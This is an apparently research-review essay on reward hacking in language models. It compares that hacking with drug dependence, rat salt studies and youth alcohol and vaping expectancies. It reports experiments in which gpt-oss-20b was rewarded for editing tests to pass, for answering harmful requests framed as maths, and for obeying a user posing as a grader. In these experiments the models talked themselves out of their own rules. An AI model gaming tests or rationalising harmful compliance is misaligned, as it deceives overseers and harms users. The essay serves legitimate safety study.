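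*Countdown-Code* includes an apparent example. A trained model fails to reach the target, then writes that the tests have to pass and that rewriting the check would guarantee it. But this model had already learned from o4-mini's hacks, so it may have been repeating what it had learned. Models' written reasoning is also incomplete evidence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work showing that models often fail to mention hints they relied on.

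### Rats that wanted salt before they had enjoyed it

Animals can want something without having enjoyed it and without an explicit plan. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, demonstrated this with salt. (This is a different Robinson from Terry Robinson, who developed incentive sensitization with Berridge.)

The experiment used 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with its own sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

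After at least 50 pairings, the rats received injections that imitate the body's signals of a severe lack of sodium, a state they had never been in before. The next day, Robinson and Berridge presented the levers without salt or sugar, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they went on ignoring the third lever. When the rats tasted the salt water later that day, most of their facial reactions were signs of pleasure. A few days after their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever had lost most of its attraction.

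A prediction-error learner that relied only on past reward couldn't do this. Every experience with the lever had been bad, so the lever's value would stay negative until the rat tasted salt in the new state and began to revise it.

Incentive-salience theory does allow for a sudden change, but not in the simplest version, in which the animal's state multiplies the learned value. Multiplying a negative number by a positive one leaves it negative. Robinson and Berridge therefore use a version in which the state adds to the value:

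pull of the cue = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the value learned from past experience, κ describes the current state, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of what comes later. In a normal state κ is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2, γV(s′) is zero, and κ rises to 20, the pull becomes about +1.

Taken literally, this formula would make every cue more attractive, including the lever that predicted nothing, so the change in κ has to apply specifically to the memory of salt. Measurements in 21 other rats fit this idea. In the nucleus accumbens and several connected regions, a chemical marker of recent activity rose most when sodium-deprived rats saw the salt lever, and less with sodium deprivation alone.

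Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments with a similar result. Rats that had tasted a sour or bitter flavour mixed with salt later sought that flavour on its own when they lacked sodium, although they had not yet tasted salt in that state.

These results show that an animal can want something it has never found rewarding, but they are only a partial exception to the need for experience. The rats had tasted the salt dozens of times, and they needed to remember its taste to connect the lever with what their bodies lacked. A rat that had never encountered the salt water would have had no reason to prefer that lever to the one that predicted nothing.

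The experiment also relied on an evolved appetite. Someone who has never taken cocaine has no deficiency that cocaine would correct. A person in opioid withdrawal has something like one, but only because of previous opioid use.

The effect has limits even with salt. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments, sodium-deprived rats failed to perform an action that would have earned them salt until they had tasted salt again while deprived. They suggest that a distinctive cue can draw an animal directly, whereas choosing an action often depends on remembering how good its result was.

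For drugs, the rat results are more relevant to people whose first experience was bad than to people who have never taken the drug. Most of the patients in Xi'an who described their first opioid remembered no comfortable effect, yet they became dependent. The rat results show that an unpleasant memory doesn't have to prevent later craving, but nobody has shown that a comparable change of state explains these patients' dependence.

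### What children expect from alcohol

People can also form expectations about a reward from what they see and hear, which caged rats can't do with salt. *Transitions Into Underage and Problem Drinking* describes a study in which children aged three to five looked at a picture of adults with a drink. Those who assumed the drink was alcohol were more likely to be drinking alcohol nine years later.

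Most children have formed expectations about alcohol by the age of nine or ten. These are generally negative, but become more favourable as children get older. Miller, Smith and Goldman found in *Emergence of Alcohol Expectancies in Childhood* that most of the increase in positive expectations took place in the third and fourth grades, when American children are about eight to ten.

The most direct evidence that these beliefs predict a first drink comes from young people who haven't had one. *Drinking During Adolescence* reports a study of abstainers aged 12 to 14. Those who expected drinking to make them more socially accepted were more likely to start, and their drinking then increased faster than their peers'.

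In *Alcohol expectancies in childhood* (2014), Jester, Wong and colleagues assessed children from families at high risk of alcoholism at four points between the ages of 6 and 17. Children with more positive expectations of alcohol developed problem drinking earlier, and starting to drink made positive expectations grow faster.

That second finding is a little surprising. If two teenagers have a first drink worth 0.5 to each, the one who expected 0.2 has a prediction error of +0.3 and the one who expected 0.8 has an error of −0.3. High expectations should make a first drink more likely, but also more likely to disappoint.

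One possible reason this doesn't happen more often is that expectations affect the experience. *Social epidemiology of early adolescent alcohol expectancies* cites studies in which college students who expected particular effects from alcohol, good or bad, were more likely to report having them that day. If the teenager who expected 0.8 enjoys the drink more because of that expectation, they may never be disappointed.

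None of this shows how much the expectations themselves cause drinking. Christiansen, Smith and colleagues, in *Using Alcohol Expectancies to Predict Adolescent Drinking Behavior after One Year*, measured what seventh and eighth graders expected from alcohol, then asked about their drinking a year later. Five of the seven kinds of expectation distinguished those who had begun problem drinking from those who had not. Christiansen and colleagues argue that measuring the expectations first strengthens the case for a causal effect, and it does help rule out the possibility that the later drinking produced them.

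But a parent's heavy drinking could explain both the children's beliefs about alcohol and their own drinking. Of the 614 children in *Alcohol expectancies in childhood*, 460 had an alcoholic parent. A parent who drinks heavily may shape a child's beliefs about alcohol, keep a supply of it at home, and pass on genes that increase the risk of dependence.

*Social epidemiology of early adolescent alcohol expectancies* notes that positive expectations of alcohol consistently predict later drinking, whereas negative expectations have been linked to less drinking in some studies and to problem drinking in others.

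### Curiosity about e-cigarettes

The evidence on curiosity is clearer for e-cigarettes, because many surveys have asked people about them before their first use. The patients in Xi'an, by contrast, reported their curiosity years after the event, when they may have been looking for an explanation. *Ever-Use and Curiosity About Cigarettes, Cigars, Smokeless Tobacco, and Electronic Cigarettes* (Persoskie, Donaldson and King, 2016) used national surveys that asked students who had never used a product whether they had ever been curious about it. It describes curiosity as a main reason young people try tobacco products and a risk factor for later use.

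Researchers often measure *susceptibility*, which combines curiosity with a person's intentions and their likely response to a friend's offer. The Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health, a US survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, included 5,156 people aged 12 to 17 who had never used tobacco, marijuana or alcohol. Those who were susceptible to e-cigarettes had about 2.2 times the odds of trying one by the following year (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 3.18), after adjustment for other risk factors.

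Whether young people start vaping is also linked to how harmful they think it is. The review *Interventions to change vaping harm perceptions* includes a study of 10,081 young people who had never smoked or vaped. Those who thought vaping did no harm, a little harm or some harm were more likely to start within a year than those who thought it did a lot of harm.

The exploration condition still holds despite expectations and curiosity, because these people have learned nothing from nicotine itself before they use it. Expectations and curiosity affect whether they try it, which the surveys of drug use recorded as the uptake rate. They may also affect the opportunity rate, if curious people look for a chance to try it.

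Curiosity also varies with a person's surroundings. In *Association of e-Cigarette Advertising, Parental Influence, and Peer Influence*, 29.0% of never-users who had seen e-cigarette advertising in the past month were curious about vaping in 2019, compared with 15.4% of those who hadn't. Young people who said most of their friends vaped had about five times the odds of being curious as those with no friends who did. These comparisons come from single surveys, so they can't show that friends or advertisements caused the curiosity. But they make the link between curiosity and later use harder to interpret, because a friend who makes someone curious about vaping can also give them their first e-cigarette.

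## Whether people and models avoid exposure because of their values

A person's values help determine whether they ever take a drug, as do their expectations and curiosity. If someone refuses cocaine for the sake of their family and so never learns what it feels like, both their values and their lack of exposure can explain their restraint. Turner and two people who replied to his 2022 essay disagreed about how these two explanations fit together, and about whether a trained AI system could restrain itself in the same way.

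### Refusing to find out

Turner's account depends on the order in which people learn things. A child learns through reward to care about dogs long before hearing of any way to manipulate the reward itself. By the time they understand wireheading as an adult, they have concerns that it would destroy. Turner similarly expects a cleaning robot to leave its reward button alone, because it can predict that pressing the button would train it to neglect the rubbish.

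Values can prevent exposure only if they form first, and Turner accepts this. If an AI might press the button by accident early in training, he advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effects of pressing it, much as parents keep cocaine away from small children. So on his account, lack of exposure protects the learner while its values are forming.

He also concedes that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. He expects reward to be a secondary motive, weaker than the concerns that formed before it.

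Steven Byrnes, who thinks of the human brain as a reinforcement learner that plans, gives exploration a larger role. He pointed out that complete exploration would include taking every addictive drug many times and dropping an anvil on your own head. A sensible designer would therefore let an agent use foresight to decide what to try. The same foresight lets the agent choose to leave cocaine out of its experience, and Byrnes says he avoids highly addictive drugs for this reason.

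Turner gave a similar example with fruit. An agent that has learned to like raspberries, which give a reward of 1, comes to a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. It predicts that eating the blueberry would retrain it to seek blueberries. If it would otherwise eat 100 more raspberries in its life, entering the maze could make it lose nearly all of them and gain none. Yet one blueberry would give as much reward as all 100 raspberries, and a second would double the total.

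Another participant objected that an agent able to predict its own retraining could also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would do so. That seems likely, because EfficientZero compares plans by expected reward, whereas Turner's agent compares them by the raspberries they would yield. Turner replied that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before anyone knew the brain had reward circuitry, so a person can foresee the retraining without treating reward as the goal.

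Foresight could also lead an agent to seek exposure. One participant noticed that earlier work on learned goals seemed to predict that an agent would eat the blueberry in order to stay fond of raspberries, because training preserves whatever scores well. Byrnes thought that each prediction could be right for a different kind of learning. If training evaluates a whole policy at the end of each attempt, scoring well helps preserve the policy. If the learner's wants change with each experience, as he thinks people's do, the learner has to avoid experiences that would change them for the worse.

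A language model in policy-gradient training fits neither case exactly. If it earns reward by cheating while generating a rationale that the cheating is harmless, training will make both the cheating and the rationale more likely.

### When reward and task differ a little all the time

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Byrnes that incomplete exploration would teach a learner to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two agreed almost perfectly in practice. He thought that unless the designers took extraordinary care, the two would differ even in ordinary, intended behaviour, so the learner could find the difference without exploring anything unusual. He expected training to favour a policy that picks whatever it predicts will earn reward over one that tries to complete the task.

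The two-option calculation for policy gradients supports him on the timing. Suppose one attempt in ten already caters to the grader a little and earns 0.02 more than the rest. This behaviour reaches half of all attempts after about 660 units of time, where one unit is 1/η. A hack that starts at 1 in 1,000 attempts and earns a full point more takes about 1,010 units. A common behaviour with a tiny advantage can therefore spread sooner than a rare one with a large advantage. GRPO may widen the gap, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a small difference count as much as a large one.

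Byrnes answered that reward and task completion go together in the first few training examples, so the learner might come to want the task, the reward, or some of each. He thinks it is hard to predict which. But if it comes to want mainly the task, and by then understands its own situation, it can avoid cases where one occurs without the other, to keep them from changing what it wants. Reward and task then don't have to agree perfectly, as long as the learner recognises the exceptions in time.

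Another participant thought this plausible if the exceptions were few and extreme, such as seizing control of the reward, but much less so if small deviations were everywhere. For example, a system trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater wanted to hear. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that reward isn't the only influence on a policy. Training also includes *regularisation*, which means terms that favour some policies for reasons other than reward, such as a KL penalty.

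Much of this disagreement seems to come from imagining different kinds of hijacking reward. Cocaine is rare, powerful and easy to recognise, so a person can decide in advance never to touch it. Flattery earns a slightly better rating in almost any conversation, so an agent can't avoid every conversation where it would be rewarded. Byrnes's argument works well for rewards like cocaine, but to resist rewards like flattery, an agent would need values that persist while the reward is already acting on it.

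### Evolution as the source of the reluctance

In a separate discussion with Byrnes, one participant drew a different conclusion from the fact that most people don't want cocaine. He argued that if our desires came only from learning from reward within a lifetime, wireheading would attract us. Since it mostly doesn't, he concluded that our reluctance must come from evolution, a learning process that ran over many generations and left us caring about the real world in a particular way.

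He thought it would be very hard to get the same result by training an agent alone, because the designer would have to stop at exactly the right level of intelligence. A dim agent rewarded for pressing a button would be content with a video of the button. A slightly smarter one would care about the real button, and one a little smarter still would notice the wire leading from the button to its reward and start to care about that.

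Byrnes disagrees that cleverness would lead an agent to short the wire. An agent that keeps learning would watch the video, receive no reward, and conclude that the video wasn't the real thing. It could know all about wires and still not want to short one, because it would judge the plan by its existing values, which the plan hasn't yet changed. For the same reason, he doesn't think anyone can get hooked on a drug just by understanding how it works. If the agent did cut into the wall and short the wire, its values would change and it would want to do it again.

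Evolution shapes what people avoid, partly by setting the rewards themselves. Byrnes gives the example of the fear of heights, an inborn reaction that leads people to learn flexible ways of staying away from cliffs. A participant in another discussion suggested that evolution had time to adjust human learning to resist the kinds of reward hacking that harmed our ancestors most. But those ancestors never encountered purified cocaine, so any evolved protection against it would have to be a side effect of something more general. Cocaine use among American students also halved within a few years as beliefs about its dangers changed. Evolution can't work that fast, although the fear that the new beliefs aroused may have evolved.

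If the evolutionary account is even partly right, human abstinence is weak evidence about trained models, because some of people's restraint would come from a process that models never went through.

### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) offers another reason why an agent might decline to wirehead. He thinks the brain's reward signals are evidence of how valuable something is, much as signals from the retina are evidence of how far away it is. The agent is trying to obtain the value rather than the signal. On this view, a drug that produces the signal without the value is like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause.

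Turner arrives at this view by rejecting two alternatives. If the reward signal were the goal, the best possible life would be pressing a button that produced it, yet we regard compulsive doomscrolling as a problem and can resist it on reflection. If reward were the satisfaction of learned goals, such as seeing one's children flourish, we would still have to explain how those goals were learned, because learning them seems to require already having a goal. He avoids this regress because he thinks reward can shape goals mechanically, without the learner aiming at anything.

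Bayes' rule shows what discounting the signal would mean. If you think there is a 10% chance that cocaine is good for you, and you believe it would feel wonderful either way, then feeling wonderful leaves the chance at 10%. If you instead believe it would certainly feel wonderful if it were good but would have only a 10% chance of feeling wonderful if it were bad, the same experience raises the chance to about 53%. Knowing that the drug acts directly on the brain should lead you to the first belief.

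Real brains don't seem to discount so cleanly. De Font-Reaulx shows that temporal-difference learning can reach the correct values if the signal is right on average, but not if it is systematically misleading. His example is an agent for whom healthy eating is what matters but whose signal responds to sugar. Opioids also mislead systematically, and people who know that heroin is a drug still become dependent on it. In his theory, reflection can correct a learned value (he wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories), but with opioids that correction has to compete with a signal that arrives with every dose.

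If an agent reasons as de Font-Reaulx describes, a first dose from a known source should change very little, whereas Byrnes considers one dose dangerous because it changes the values the agent will use to judge the next.

### Values that work through avoidance

In a hypothetical example, 2,000 people each receive one offer of a drug. Half of them care deeply about something the drug would threaten, and 10% of this group accept. In the other half, 60% accept. One user in five becomes dependent, whatever they care about, so there are 20 dependent people in the first group and 120 in the second.

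In this example, values reduce dependence to a sixth, entirely by preventing exposure. The restraint can't be split into a share due to values and a share due to lack of exposure, because the values cause the lack of exposure, just as a roof keeps a floor dry by keeping the rain out.

Suppose a hospital gives the same drug to all 2,000 people. If one user in five becomes dependent, each group of 1,000 has 200 dependent people. A researcher who saw only the hospital's figures would conclude that values made no difference. This is true of what happens after a dose, but the researcher would miss the large effect that values have on who takes the drug voluntarily.

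So the claim that people abstain mostly because they lack exposure, and hardly at all because of their values, is ambiguous until someone explains why they lack exposure. Three kinds of case can distinguish the possible explanations.

*Chance lack of opportunity* keeps some people from using a drug, regardless of their values. Many of the older men in the US surveys, who had never had a chance to try cocaine, are probably examples. When a drug becomes newly available, as heroin did for the soldiers in Vietnam, it becomes easier to tell why people had abstained. Those who had only lacked the opportunity would be expected to start using it, while those with reasons to refuse would keep refusing. The equivalent for a model is a loophole that appears in training for the first time.

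*Forced exposure*, as with the surgical patient on morphine, removes avoidance. If patients with strong attachments still became dependent less often, refusing offers of the drug couldn't explain it. Differences in biology or pain still could, so a good study would have to measure both. Developers can force exposure on a model by adding demonstrations of a hack to its supervised data, or by rewarding hacks in tasks where the model is likely to produce them.

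*Restraint after exposure* is the most common kind of evidence and the hardest to interpret. A person who has used a drug repeatedly and then stops is certainly not protected by inexperience. But something other than values may explain why they stopped, such as a change of surroundings like the one the soldiers experienced when they came home. Also, most people who have used a drug chose to, so they may care less about avoiding it than those who refused.

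### Twenty offers and 51,200 rollouts

Even if values explained all of a person's restraint, a model with equally strong values could end up hijacked, because training tests its values much more often than life tests a person's.

Suppose the woman whose friend offers her cocaine gets one such offer a year for twenty years, and her values make her refuse 999 times in 1,000. The chance that she ever accepts is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. A model with the same lapse rate, trained for 200 steps with 256 rollouts each, would lapse an average of 51 times in 51,200 rollouts, and a run with no lapses is practically impossible. To match her 2% risk, the model's lapse rate would have to be about one in 2.6 million rollouts.

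Even if she lapses, she may not become dependent. About a fifth of cocaine users do at some point, so her overall risk of dependence is roughly 0.4%. The figure of 51 for the model assumes that none of its lapses is reinforced, but each of them can be, and reinforcement makes further lapses more frequent.

The run is like a town of 2,560 people who each get 20 offers. In a real town, about 51 would accept at some point, and the rest would carry on as before. In training, all the rollouts come from one policy, so each person who accepted would make everyone else in town slightly more likely to accept.

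A person can also regret a lapse and decide not to repeat it. A policy-gradient update makes a rewarded lapse more likely, even if the model wrote partway through that it was doing something wrong. The model can learn from regret only if regret changes what it does in a later rollout and that rollout scores well.

The woman's lapse rate won't be constant. If one of her twenty offers comes in a terrible week when she would accept one time in ten, her total risk rises from 2% to about 12%. A model's lapses may cluster too, on problems it can't solve honestly. If all 51 fall on a tenth of the tasks, the lapse rate there is 1 in 100, and by the 1/p rule the behaviour should take over those tasks about ten times sooner than at 1 in 1,000.

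People can reduce how many offers they get as well as refuse them. The woman can stop going to her friend's parties, but a model in training has to attempt whatever tasks the developer gives it. The model can still influence what it tries within a task, and models fine-tuned to hold back exploration have resisted reinforcement of a behaviour. Byrnes sees this kind of avoidance in AI systems as both a danger and a possible safeguard, because it would lock in whatever values the system had at the time, including any its designers had got wrong.

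### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

One way to test whether values survive so many samples is to train them into a model, then reward it for violating them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters.

A short constitution gave the model five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid helping anyone cause serious harm, prefer six particular cheeses, and favour America. The original model has no preference for those cheeses or for America, so the last two rules make it easy to see whether the training worked. Of the constitution's three versions, one gave no reasons for the rules, one gave the reason that the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four from loyalty to America.

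This *character training* had three stages. The model first trained on about 13,000 to 14,000 synthetic documents describing an assistant that follows the rules, then on 5,104 example answers, about 40% of them to questions where a rule applied. Finally, it went through 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another model judged its answers against the constitution. By the end, it almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies.

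For the coding test, Khursheed and colleagues trained the original model and the versions with assigned rules and America-based rules in some of the hackable environments from Yudelson and Ivanov's work. Training ran for 50 steps of 40 tasks with eight attempts at each task, or 16,000 attempts in all. They then measured hacking on new programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass. The prompt included an instruction to stop and report such tests.

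| Model | Hacking before | After ordinary coding training | After training that rewarded hacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 3% | not run | 38% |
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| America-based rules | below 6.4% | 6.4% | 13% |

Character training did not prevent the model from learning to hack. Hacking stayed rare after ordinary coding training, in which the model couldn't pass by editing the tests, so the rewarded loopholes caused most of the increase.

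Khursheed and colleagues found that the two versions differed no more than repeated runs of the same version, so the gap between 52% and 13% is weak evidence for giving a model reasons for its rules. The 52% is an average of only two runs, because they had to discard the third. They also ran character training only once for each constitution.

By the 1/p rule, a model that starts at 0.5% should take about six times as long to learn a hack as one that starts at 3%, but the model with assigned rules had caught up within 50 steps. The rates before training may be misleading because they come from tests with a strict warning against hacking. The training environments used their own prompts, under which the model may have hacked far more often. Even at 0.5%, 16,000 attempts would contain about 80 hacks.

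The rule against gaming evaluations may also never have applied to this kind of work in practice. Before any hacks were rewarded, the character-trained models hacked about as often as the original model on a second set of impossible tasks, based on real software projects. They behaved better than the original on simple written requests, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". Even after learning to hack code, they gamed these requests about half as often as the original did. The models seem to have followed the rule best in the kind of conversation where they learned it.

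Mixing more conversation about the constitution into the training didn't reduce hacking on programming tasks. When questions about the constitution made up about a quarter of what the models generated, the models gamed 24% to 26% of the written requests, compared with 37% when ordinary chat replaced those questions. But they hacked the impossible programming tasks at least as often as the models given ordinary chat.

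### Keeping the rule and narrowing what it covers

Khursheed and colleagues' other experiment is a better test of values, because the models did follow the relevant rule beforehand. The researchers rewarded answers to harmful requests written as maths problems and penalised answers to the same requests in plain language. At the start, the original model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of new requests written as maths, compared with 0.3% for the version with no reasons for its rules.

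After 60 steps, the original model was at 82% and the character-trained models averaged 60%. After 120 steps, they were about equal. A 27-fold difference in the starting rate therefore caused only a short delay.

In a control run where all the maths problems in training were harmless, the rate of harmful answers still rose to about the original model's starting level. Getting used to answering harmless requests in the form of maths problems seems to have undone most of the protection, even though no harmful answer was rewarded.

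The rule about harm didn't cause the delay either. A model whose constitution lacked that rule started just as low and reached 59% after 60 steps, within the range of the models whose constitutions included it.

In their written reasoning, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers. The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. One character-trained model decided that using stolen credit cards was acceptable because the crime was non-violent. So the character-trained models still consulted their rules, but concluded that the rules didn't cover the request.

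This is a problem for Turner's account if it is meant to cover models like these. He expects learned values to resist whatever would replace them. Here, reward could act on the reasoning that applied the value to the case. Whenever a model reasoned its way around the rule and scored well, the update strengthened that reasoning as well as the answer. Reminding the model of the rule helped only a little. Khursheed and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking its constitution, and compared this with a sentence about restating the problem. The outcome changed in 677 of 3,458 cases, 524 of them towards refusal, a net improvement of about 11 percentage points.

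In Byrnes's argument, the agent refuses because it predicts that the reward would change it. This experiment wasn't designed to produce that kind of foresight. The constitution specified which requests the models should refuse, but didn't mention protecting their values from training. A model that understood its situation better might refuse more firmly, or it might find better arguments for giving in.

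The training was also harsher than a developer would normally allow. It was designed to reward harmful answers in maths form, and every coding environment had a loophole. The model was also small by current standards. Stronger character training in a larger model could lower the lapse rate much further, which would be consistent with Anthropic's reported trouble getting Claude to find hacks.

In a last variation, Khursheed and colleagues trained the original model with a different cue, an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders and says that cautious answers get low scores. Before this training, the model gave no harmful answers to 313 test requests with this opening. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them. In 94% of those cases, its reasoning included the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply. This is close to the policy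 that Christiano expected training to favour, but the prompt had supplied the idea, and the team ran the experiment only once.
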